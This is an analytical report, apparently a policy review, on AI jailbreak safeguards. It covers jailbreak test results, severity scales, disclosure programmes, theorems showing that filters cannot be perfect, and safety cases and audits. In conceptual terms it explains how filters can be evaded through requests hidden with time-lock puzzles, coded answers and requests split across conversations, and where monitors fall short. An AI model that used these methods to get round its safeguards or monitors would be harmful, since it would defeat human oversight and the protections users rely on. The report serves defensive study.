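The standard is useful mainly for identifying weak safeguards, because passing it shows only that a model resists a basic set of attacks. Failing it is strong evidence that the developer left out known protections. The announcement suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. They would be wise to limit refusals of harmless requests as well, or a supplier could pass by blocking legitimate chemistry questions too.

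In Will Knight's AI Lab newsletter, the Harvard computer scientist Stephen Casper says that a major misuse incident in the near or medium term will "almost certainly" involve a system without state-of-the-art safeguards. This is plausible because an attacker can try several models and use whichever one answers. But that model must also be capable enough for the attack, and FAR.AI did not check whether the answers it obtained were accurate.

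### What zero finds can and cannot show

No success in 1,000 random attacks does not mean that no attack works. If a share $p$ of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of missing every one of them in 1,000 independent draws would be $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this chance at 5% gives the largest share that the result leaves reasonably open:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%$$

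If 0.3% of the more than 100 million possible combinations worked, there would be about 300,000 working jailbreaks, and an attacker drawing at random would need about 230 attempts for an even chance of finding one. The test provides even weaker evidence about any single type of attack. The researchers spread their random draws over 23 basic strategies, or about 43 draws each, and a strategy with a success rate of almost 7% could still fail all 43 times.

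These limits apply only to FAR.AI's own building blocks. The test gives no statistical bound for a new method or for an attacker who learns from each refusal.

On August 3, five days after the leaderboard appeared, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. They may have meant one of the universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI reported on July 9, a few days before FAR.AI tested the model, or a later one. The essay therefore doesn't necessarily correct FAR.AI's result, even though Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive.

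The two results are compatible. The UK institute's experts adapted their attacks, had inside information and tested the model on long agent tasks, while FAR.AI used fixed attacks in ordinary chat. OpenAI had also worked on blocking the jailbreaks that the institute had reported. Even so, the estimate of more than $14,000 is the cost of one inefficient way of searching, and it looks much less reassuring beside a team that often needed only hours.

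Gray Swan (2026), a security company that also does private evaluations for AI developers, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker in December. It says it funds the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's newest Gemini models were the best at ignoring malicious instructions planted in documents, and attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had done badly on FAR.AI's jailbreaks, but the two tests cover different models and threats, so neither ranks Google's safety overall. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a test of single attempts would not detect.

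### The results beside the promises

Anthropic's result is consistent with its policy commitment to use classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. It doesn't prove that Anthropic kept that commitment, because nobody ran FAR.AI's attacks on the 2025 system. FAR.AI's search does support Anthropic's more modest aim of making universal jailbreaks slow and difficult to find, at least for simple attacks.

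The evidence on OpenAI's safeguards is mixed. Its framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe harm. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model and wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to find one. The UK institute's testers often needed only hours, but they had exceptional access, and an ordinary attacker would also risk losing the account. On OpenAI's own difficult test cases, its monitor caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content but only 80.6% of high-risk cyber content.

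Google's result is harder to compare with a promise. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Forum's members, which include Google, commonly promise additional safeguards once a model reaches a threshold and could enable serious harm without them. The 249 jailbreaks would break such a promise only if Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached a threshold in the relevant field. Whether or not outsiders accept Google's assessment of the model, they have no fixed level of robustness to hold the company to.

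SpaceXAI's result is similarly hard to assess. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits xAI, Google DeepMind and three other developers with fuller safety frameworks than before, but says these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. Grok 4.5's result is poor by any reasonable standard, but readers can't tell from a framework without a numerical threshold what result would have been good enough. FAR.AI gave all four companies its unredacted findings before publication so they could correct errors and fix weaknesses.

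### How to grade a bypass

FAR.AI counts every universal jailbreak equally, although one that produces a working attack on a power grid matters more than one that produces a common scam. After the dispute over the Amazon report, which had led the US government to restrict Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

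Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with it than with the tools they already have. Breadth is how many kinds of target or task it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could find it. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new and rates CJS-0.

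In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released a similar draft for the whole industry. Kumari, in *Explained*, writes that it is meant to provide a common way to measure attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards and decide which weaknesses need attention. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* sets out the draft's rules and compares it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws.

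| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Forum's draft, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top score for capability gain | Output at an expert's level, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences | Attacks about as capable as the model could carry out without safeguards |
| No capability gain | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | Zero; the platform's usual policies and software-flaw ratings apply |
| Lowest score for breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on one action or target and cannot be adapted |
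| Combining the scores | The sum sets a minimum level | Scores for severity and likelihood are added, with capability gain as both floor and ceiling |
| Judgement | Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it | Not described by Tom's Hardware |
| Status | Early draft, open to criticism | Open for comment until December 21; not yet for use |

The two schemes differ mainly in how they rate jailbreaks with a small capability gain. Under Anthropic's rule, such a jailbreak can still reach a high level if it is public, easy to use and effective on many tasks. The Forum's ceiling seems designed to prevent that. Anthropic's rule rates a technique with no gain at zero, however widespread it is, but even a slight gain lets the other three axes count in full. A developer and a researcher who disagree about whether a technique gives any gain could therefore end up several levels apart.

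Anthropic's rule against lowering a level is a sensible protection when the developer grades its own product. Reviewers can raise a level if the jailbreak has produced one especially dangerous result, if no fix is likely soon, or if the technique becomes worse when combined with others.

### Existing tools as the baseline

Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools helps avoid overrating one that gives attackers little they don't already have. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a model that helps someone flood a website with traffic, a service that criminals can already buy. Rating such a jailbreak as critical would waste repair teams' time and could encourage governments to withdraw a useful model over a minor problem.

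It is hard to decide what counts as an existing tool. Anthropic includes comparable publicly deployed resources, and Tom's Hardware mentions other language models with fewer safeguards. Suppose two models have the same rare ability and attackers can jailbreak both. Reviewers would rate the capability gain from each jailbreak as zero, because the other model already offers the same help. Yet attackers have the ability only because neither company has fixed its model. This could easily happen, given how weak FAR.AI found the safeguards on Grok and Gemini.

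One remedy would be to exclude help that other models give only because their safeguards have failed. Reviewers would then compare the help a jailbreak gives with what is available from ordinary software, published information and other models working as intended. Models with no safeguards would still count, since their help will remain available whatever other developers do.

As in the dispute over the Amazon report, reviewers also need to consider how much help a bypass would unlock on the hardest problems the model can solve, not only what the researchers demonstrated. The Forum's top score, which compares the jailbroken model with an unguarded one, comes closer to measuring this.

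Every rating needs a date because the baseline changes over time. If rival tools improve, the number of jailbreaks rated serious could fall from one year to the next even if the filters stay the same, so a fall does not necessarily mean that safeguards have improved.

Not every scale works this way. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score combines the share of vendors affected, $V$, the share of models affected, $M$, how many subjects the technique can be adapted to, $R$, and the quality of the output, $F$:

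$$\text{score} = 10\,(0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)$$

In 0DIN's worked example, a technique scores 6.95 out of 10 if it affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, covers two of three subjects and has 80% output quality. The formula doesn't account for existing tools, so a technique that releases only textbook facts could score as high as one that releases a new attack. This score measures how widely safeguards have failed better than the other two scales do, but they are better measures of the resulting danger, so a repair team has reason to use both.

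Neither draft would transfer easily to biology. Anthropic's capability axis gives most weight to output that helps experts, which suits cybersecurity, where experts do much of the worst damage. In biology, both Anthropic and OpenAI have thresholds that cover helping people with little training. A jailbreak that only yields a clear explanation of known methods might help a novice a great deal, even if it adds nothing for a virologist.

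### Reporting a bypass

A severity scale helps only if researchers can report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say most developers make this difficult. Both have an interest in the matter because they find and report jailbreaks themselves, but they base much of their case on the companies' published terms.

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks, which researchers must apply to join. Participants sign a nondisclosure agreement and cannot see the criteria the company uses to grade their findings. Anthropic forbids them to discuss jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs and findings. It is unclear whether a participant who finds that a jailbreak also works on a rival's model may tell the rival.

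Some secrecy is necessary, because a working jailbreak for biological weapons should not become public before the developer has blocked it. Permanent secrecy is harder to justify, and it distorts the evidence. Developers can announce that a bounty produced no universal jailbreak, but a participant who believes the company graded a success as a failure cannot publish the details. Such announcements are therefore weaker evidence than the same result from a tester who was free to contradict the developer.

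Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without a nondisclosure agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic created it because of government pressure after the suspension, and they would like the company to offer the same terms for jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons.

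Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. The buttons let users mark an answer as unsafe but not explain the technique that produced it. Developers can often block a particular technique within days, as OpenAI's exchanges with the UK institute suggest, though Google is right that a general solution to jailbreaks will take years. SpaceXAI refers researchers to an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

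Developers may also have legal reasons not to acknowledge a report, because a written record that they knew about a weakness could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. Public statistics on reports and repair times would weaken this incentive to stay silent, because outsiders could see that reports went unanswered.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that secrecy agreements cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want the agreements to allow reports to governments and other affected developers. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreaks, grade them, notify every affected company at once and set a deadline for publication. It would be modelled on CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

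Parts of this system already exist. Frontier Model Forum members have had an agreement since March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, though developers outside the Forum may not benefit. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The tool still depends on developers to respond, and without their cooperation a clearinghouse could do little more than publish that a weakness exists.

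## Proofs that filters cannot be perfect

Red-teaming can reveal a filter's weaknesses, but it cannot show that none remain. Several groups of computer scientists have proved that, under stated assumptions, no filter can avoid mistakes. Their proofs don't measure how often a real filter fails, and are useful mainly for separating the errors that better engineering could remove from those that need a different kind of safeguard.

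### Filters with less computing power than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, July 2025) considers a powerful, untrusted model with a filter in front of it. Engineers can send the model test prompts while they train the filter, but the finished filter cannot read the model's weights and has to run much faster than the model. The speed requirement is reasonable because a developer that could build an equally powerful filter could train a new model instead, and would still have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. The filter must also accept nearly all harmless prompts, so blocking everything doesn't count as a solution.

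The theorem depends on computational indistinguishability. Suppose a program receives one prompt, drawn at random from either a harmless collection or a harmful one. The two collections are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient program can guess the source noticeably better than a coin toss. A program with unlimited time might still tell them apart, but an efficient filter that accepts 99% of the harmless prompts must also accept very nearly 99% of the harmful ones.

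Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, someone could build a model, and a matching source of harmful prompts, that defeat every filter much faster than the model. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that a person can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a long computation. In the version used in the proof, which dates from 1996, the solver starts with a number $r$, squares it $t$ times and keeps only the remainder after division by $n$:

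$$s = r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

The creator knows two secret prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, whose product is $n$, and can therefore replace the huge exponent with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. If $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, the exponent is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 60, so the creator only has to calculate $s = 2^4 = 16$. Someone who knows only that $n=77$ reaches 16 after ten squarings. In a real puzzle, the primes are far too large to find and $t$ can be enormous. Extra processors hardly help, because each squaring depends on the result of the one before. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, but cryptographers have assumed for decades that none exists.

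The proof uses a time-lock puzzle to hide a request in an ordinary-looking prompt. A language model makes random choices as it writes, and Ball and colleagues show how to recover those choices from the finished text. An encrypted message also looks random, so it can replace the random choices when the prompt is written. The key to the message is the solution to the puzzle. The specially built model has time to solve the puzzle, read the hidden request and answer it, but the filter does not, and without the key it cannot detect the message.

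No ordinary model behaves like this, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may seem contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The warning is fair, but one example doesn't show how often such weaknesses become real.

The formal theorem covers only filters that run much faster than the model, meaning that their running time grows more slowly than $t^\epsilon$, where $t$ is the model's running time and $\epsilon$ is some unspecified number below 1. If $\epsilon$ were one half and the model needed a trillion steps, the filter would be limited to roughly a million. A filter that uses a tenth as much computation as its model might therefore fall outside the theorem. Two other versions of the result cover any filter that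 runs in a feasible time, even one more powerful than the model, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing an encryption key.

A filter could also rewrite prompts instead of judging them, which might destroy a hidden message. Ball and colleagues show that a message can survive rewriting if a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in text, can survive the same edits. Nobody has yet built a watermark that provably survives every rewording, so their result does not rule out this defence entirely.

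### Filters that read the answer

In the construction for prompts, the model answers the hidden request openly, so an output filter could still block the answer if the harm is recognisable.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate result that also covers filters with more computing power than the model. They assume that the outside world determines how harmful an answer is, and that neither the model nor the filter can consult the world beforehand. For any model, they construct another whose answers are harmful but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's. The construction again relies on a time-lock puzzle, but here only "the world" solves it.

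The theorem is most relevant to answers whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. It is much less relevant to written instructions for making a weapon, because instructions that a novice can understand can usually be understood by a specialist or a well-trained classifier too.

One exception is an answer written in a secret code. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) assume that a filter sees only the answer, that the user may know any code, and that the model can apply it perfectly. Every permitted text then stands for a forbidden one under some code, so a filter that has to block every text that could carry forbidden content must block everything. They concede that models may apply codes unreliably, although access to software tools could make them more accurate. Their impossibility result also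 doesn't cover filters that read the request together with the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

### Rules that no program can apply exactly

With enough computing time, a filter could solve the time-lock puzzles, but for some policies no amount of time is enough. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, preprint, November 2026) treats a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as a program that reads a prompt and an output and always returns a verdict. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, and exact if it also allows every permitted one. Soundness alone does not make a guard usable, since a guard that blocks everything is sound.

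A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always determine, in finite time, whether an output breaks it. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact guard exists for a model that can produce every finite text if and only if the policy is decidable.

If such an algorithm exists, engineers can use it as the guard. Conversely, someone with an exact guard can use it to classify any text. They search through prompts until they find one that makes the model produce that text. The search always ends, because the model can produce every text. The guard's output for that prompt and text is then the correct classification, so the search and the guard together form the required algorithm.

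The same reasoning shows that a guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, engineers could correct them with a list of exceptions and have an exact guard, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A sound guard never lets through a forbidden output, so all of its infinitely many mistakes are permitted outputs that it blocks.

Not every policy is undecidable. A keyword filter can exactly enforce a ban on a list of words, for instance.

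Policies about what a program does when it runs are harder. Suppose a policy forbids programs that delete the user's files, and a model writes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and deletes the files if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have found no such number but have not proved that none exists, so nobody knows whether the program breaks the policy. A sound guard has to block the program unless it can prove the program is harmless.

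No algorithm can settle every such case, though a future proof could settle this one. For any computation, a programmer can write a program that runs the computation and deletes the files only if the computation finishes. An exact guard would therefore reveal whether any given computation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this limit to essentially every policy about a program's results, and Amer and colleagues adapt it to the actions a program takes.

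Running the program gives only a partial answer. If it deletes the files, it is harmful, but if it has done nothing after a week, it might still delete them later. Programs that are certain to stop within a known time are easier to check, because a guard can run them to the end in an isolated environment.

A monitor that watches a program run can sometimes be exact even when a guard that reads the program's code cannot. The monitor could let the number-checking program run and stop it before its first deletion, if it ever reached one. Amer and colleagues require a definite list of forbidden actions, and the monitor must see each action and be able to stop it in advance. OpenAI's monitor for Astra can intervene too late to meet these conditions. Monitoring also doesn't solve the problem if the forbidden act is delivering a dangerous text, because the monitor would first have to decide whether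 the text was forbidden.

### What undecidability leaves open

Real models have a maximum output length, so the number of possible outputs is finite. An exact guard therefore exists in principle, even if it is only a huge table of the correct verdict for each output. If the policy is undecidable, no general method can take a length limit and produce the matching guard, but engineers might still build one for a particular system.

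An infinite number of mistakes also does not imply a high error rate, because the mistakes could all be on texts that nobody requests. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, some sound guard blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. Most of the filter errors described in earlier sections have more ordinary causes than undecidability.

Attackers don't follow the normal pattern of use, however. Let $\alpha$ be the share of uses that come from attackers, $\sigma$ their chance of obtaining a forbidden output, and $\lambda$ the least damage that such an output does. Then

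$$\text{expected loss per use} \ge \alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

If one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds 2% of the time, only one use in five million causes harm. If each success causes $1 billion in damage, the expected loss is still $200 per use. (All three numbers are invented.) A filter's average accuracy would hardly reflect this risk.

Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy state what error rate it tolerates, for which pattern of use and against which adversary. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's does this. Amer and colleagues also warn against assuming that blocking an answer does no harm, because a filter might withhold a warning or a remedy. The theorem covers only the number of blocked outputs, so it cannot show that any of them were valuable, but security researchers made a similar complaint when Anthropic restricted Fable 5.

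### Many permitted requests, one forbidden purpose

A filter that enforces its policy perfectly can still fail to detect a user's purpose if it judges each exchange separately. In their 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues point out that a forbidden output often consists of harmless parts. A user can request these parts in separate conversations and combine them elsewhere. The user must know how to divide the task and put the results together, which rules out some attackers.

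Privacy researchers met the same problem earlier. Organisations removed names from databases before publishing them, but a combination of ordinary details, such as postcode, date of birth and sex, could still identify a person. One response was differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what published data reveal about any individual.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, apply similar reasoning to language models. They measure how much a set of replies helps an attacker infer the answer to a forbidden question. If the attacker gives the right answer a probability of $p_0$ beforehand and $p_1$ afterwards, the leakage is

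$$L = p_1 \log_2\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

An attacker who goes from 25% to 90% confidence in the right answer has gained about 1.7 bits. The full definition adds up the gains for all the forbidden answers and averages the total over the replies the model might give.

Now suppose that a safeguard limits the expected leakage from any one exchange to $\epsilon$, but keeps no record of earlier conversations. Over $k$ exchanges, the total can be no more than

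$$L_k \le k\epsilon + D_k$$

where $D_k$ measures how far the replies depend on each other once the true answer is fixed. If they don't depend on each other at all, a limit of 0.01 bits per exchange still allows up to 1 bit over 100 exchanges. Dependence can make matters worse. Suppose that a safe opens with a single digit, and that two replies each contain a random digit, chosen so that their sum ends in the right one. Either reply alone leaves all ten possibilities equally likely, but together they open the safe.

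This formula gives an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that an attacker can obtain that much. The stronger negative result is the effect on ordinary users. Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple safeguard that randomly returns empty replies often enough to keep the leakage below $\epsilon$. To keep the total below 1 bit over 1,000 independent exchanges, $\epsilon$ must be 0.001. If the most revealing exchange would otherwise leak 0.5 bits, the safeguard can return a real answer only $0.001/0.5 = 0.2\%$ of the time. Harmless users would then get one real answer in 500 wherever the safeguard applied.

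A more selective safeguard could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on how useful any safeguard can be if it meets the leakage bound. Roughly, the limit is strict when someone who knew the forbidden answer would also know most of what the legitimate user wants to learn. A vaccine researcher might therefore lose a great deal under such a safeguard, while a baker need not lose much. The limit is hard to apply in practice because a developer would have to estimate what each user already knows.

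### Which replies meet which theorem

Developers can answer these results in several ways, but no reply meets all of them.

| Reply | Hidden prompts | Coded answers | Undecidable policies | Split requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proof concerns a special model or the worst case | Strong for an ordinary model | Fairly strong | Strong for normal use, weak against attackers | Weak |
| Attackers have limited time | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
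| Disguises make answers worse | No help | Strong for some disguises | No help | No help |
| Probes are not external filters | Strong, but unproven | Promising | No help | Little help |
| Monitoring can span conversations | Little help | Little help | No help | Strong within one company |

The objection that the proofs concern special cases is strongest against Ball and colleagues' theorem on prompts. A developer that trained its own model has little reason to think that the model secretly solves time-lock puzzles. An outsider who can only send prompts to another company's model can be less sure, particularly if someone may have tampered with it. The objection barely applies to split requests, because they work on ordinary models.

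Limited effort matters most when an attacker needs many exchanges. *Bits Leaked per Query*, a conference paper from 2025, gives a minimum number of queries for learning a hidden property of a model, or for finding an attack that works. If each reply reveals $I$ bits and the attacker accepts an error rate of $\delta$, the number of queries $N$ must satisfy

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{I}$$

An attacker needs at least 664 queries if each reply reveals 0.01 bits and the error rate is 1%. In the paper's experiments on seven models, attackers who saw only the text of the answers needed about a thousand. Account monitoring would probably catch that many attempts. But in Ball and colleagues' construction, harmful prompts are easy to produce once the model exists.

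Models can lose ability when a request or answer is disguised. This is a good objection to the argument about coded answers, which assumes that the model applies any code perfectly. Anthropic measured a large loss for some attacks, although OpenAI found a jailbreak that caused almost none. The objection doesn't apply to Ball and colleagues' special model, which answers a hidden request as well as an open one, or to split requests, which need no disguise.

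The theorem on prompts does not apply to probes, because they read the model's internal activations. The model has to solve the puzzle to read the hidden request, so the probe can use the results of a computation that an outside filter lacks the compute to perform. Ball and colleagues' conclusion that "black-box access to the LLM will not suffice" is, if anything, an argument for such probes, but it doesn't guarantee that they work. A hostile model might represent the request in a form that the probe was not trained to recognise, and Google's selected probe missed many new disguises even on an ordinary model.

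Amer and colleagues' undecidability theorem also applies to probes, because it sets no limit on a guard's computing time. The prompt and the text so far determine the model's activations, so a guard with enough time could recompute what a probe reads.

Monitoring across conversations is the most direct response to the composition results, because the formula for $L_k$ assumes a safeguard with no memory. OpenAI already examines more history for accounts it considers risky. A record of the whole project may reveal a purpose that no single request does, though Glukhov and colleagues warned in 2023 that a filter with more context could still be vulnerable. If someone divides the requests between two companies, each sees only some of them and may not have enough evidence to recognise the project unless the companies share information.

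## Audits, embedded evaluators and legal duties

Users cannot see which filter screened a request or what threshold it used, so outsiders depend on the developer's account unless someone has the right to inspect the system. An inspector also needs a fixed commitment to check the system against, and developers can rewrite their commitments.

### How a promise can change

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 replaced the pledge with a narrower commitment that applies only while Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. The company made the change openly and explained it, but did not need agreement from anyone outside its own governing bodies. A pledge to pause restricts a developer little until a dangerous model is nearly ready, which is also when the pressure to drop the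 pledge is strongest.

OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company admitted its rules were outdated and tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems at the same time. Revisions can therefore strengthen protection too, so the law should allow them but require developers to publish each change and follow the version in force. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, works roughly this way.

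### From red-teaming hours to a risk limit

A developer can follow its policy exactly and still have weak safeguards. To argue that its safeguards are strong enough, it can write a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A developer can argue either that its model lacks a dangerous ability or that its safeguards keep people from misusing it, but only the second argument is available once the model has the ability.

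*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through a safety case for a hypothetical developer. The developer has to show that its assistant, with safeguards, adds less than a stated amount of expected harm each year.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps in making a weapon. Red-teamers try to get useful answers to them, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). The results give a curve for each red-teamer that relates the time spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

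Testers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. In the main test, it tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team estimates the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the estimate for illegal methods that testers cannot use.

The next step converts time into a chance of success. Let $Q$ be the number of requests a novice makes per month with an unguarded model, and $E(r)$ the total time needed to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests. Then

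$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ are the chances of success after time $t$ with the unguarded and the guarded model. In this model, safeguards never make an attack impossible. They make attackers spend longer to reach the same chance of success, and some give up first.

If $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ the damage from each success, and $f(t)$ the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, the yearly risk is

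$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt, \qquad U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

The uplift $U$ is the harm that the guarded assistant adds to what would happen with no assistant at all.

Suppose that ten novices a year make a serious attempt, and that every month of useful work with the model requires two more months of evading its safeguards. Someone willing to spend three months then gets only as far as an unguarded user would in one, and someone willing to spend a year gets as far as an unguarded user would in four months. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

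| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts a year | Success, no assistant | Success, unguarded | Success, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 3 | 0.1% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 1 | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.013 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The guarded assistant adds 0.067 successes a year, or about one every 15 years. If each causes $1 billion in damage, the added risk is $67 million a year, which is within a limit of $100 million. The unguarded assistant would add $267 million a year, which exceeds the limit.

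Red-teaming provides only some of these numbers. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts a year, and testing the filter can't show whether their estimate is right. With 20 attempts a year instead of ten, the added risk doubles to $134 million, and the same safeguards fail.

The formula can also overstate a safeguard's benefit. If evasion takes up enough of an attacker's time, the calculated chance of success is lower with the guarded assistant than with no assistant. A real attacker could give up on the model and use a library instead. A cautious developer would therefore not count on the guarded assistant to lower anyone's chance below the no-assistant baseline.

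The calculation rests on six assumptions:

- An attack takes at least two weeks of work to succeed.
- The number of attempts is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attack takes.
- Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
- Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more.

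Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but say a developer can make all of them conservative. Independence looks like the hardest assumption to make conservative, because one person can publish a universal jailbreak and reduce $E(r)$ for everyone else. The assumption about time is also doubtful. An assistant might encourage people who would never have tried alone, which raises $a$, or help them plan a larger attack, which raises $D$.

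The safety case also needs evidence that the red-teamers are more capable than real novices, that their requests are representative and that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones.

The hypothetical developer keeps testing after release because new jailbreaks will appear, and it corrects any unacceptable rise in risk within a month. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly removes all protection, but the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, so a month is fast enough. The researchers call the one-month deadline arbitrary and leave faster attacks as an open problem. This gap is serious for cybersecurity risks because attackers can copy a finished attack.

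The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000. Well-funded attackers would need a separate analysis, and Anthropic widened Fable 5's biology filter partly because it feared them. Still, an auditor could examine this safety case much more closely than a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk, because the auditor could challenge each of its numbers.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2026 proposals apply safety cases to training as well as release. A model in training has no customers to misuse it, so the developer mainly has to argue that the model will not escape or cause damage on its own. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's September proposal would be far ahead of current practice if fully implemented, though he was not sure it would be enough.

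By November 18, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before it moves to customers. Its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company still decides whether its own safety case is good enough.

OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman later proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. For the first limit, companies would mainly have to show that they can monitor the model.

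OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its models' scores, but they come from internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### What outsiders may inspect

Outside checks differ in who inspects, what inspectors may see, whether they test the safeguard itself, and what happens if it fails. The table compares two sets of legal rules with one proposal and one voluntary programme.

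| | Who inspects | What they may see | Test of the safeguard itself | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | EU AI Office; independent evaluators under the Code | Model reports; for evaluators, the model's reasoning and versions with minimal safeguards | The developer assesses its safeguards; outside access centres on the model without them | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
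| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | Published framework and reports; more by subpoena | None required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| OpenAI's proposed federal law | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The most capable models | Evaluates models and recommends safeguards | No power to block a release |
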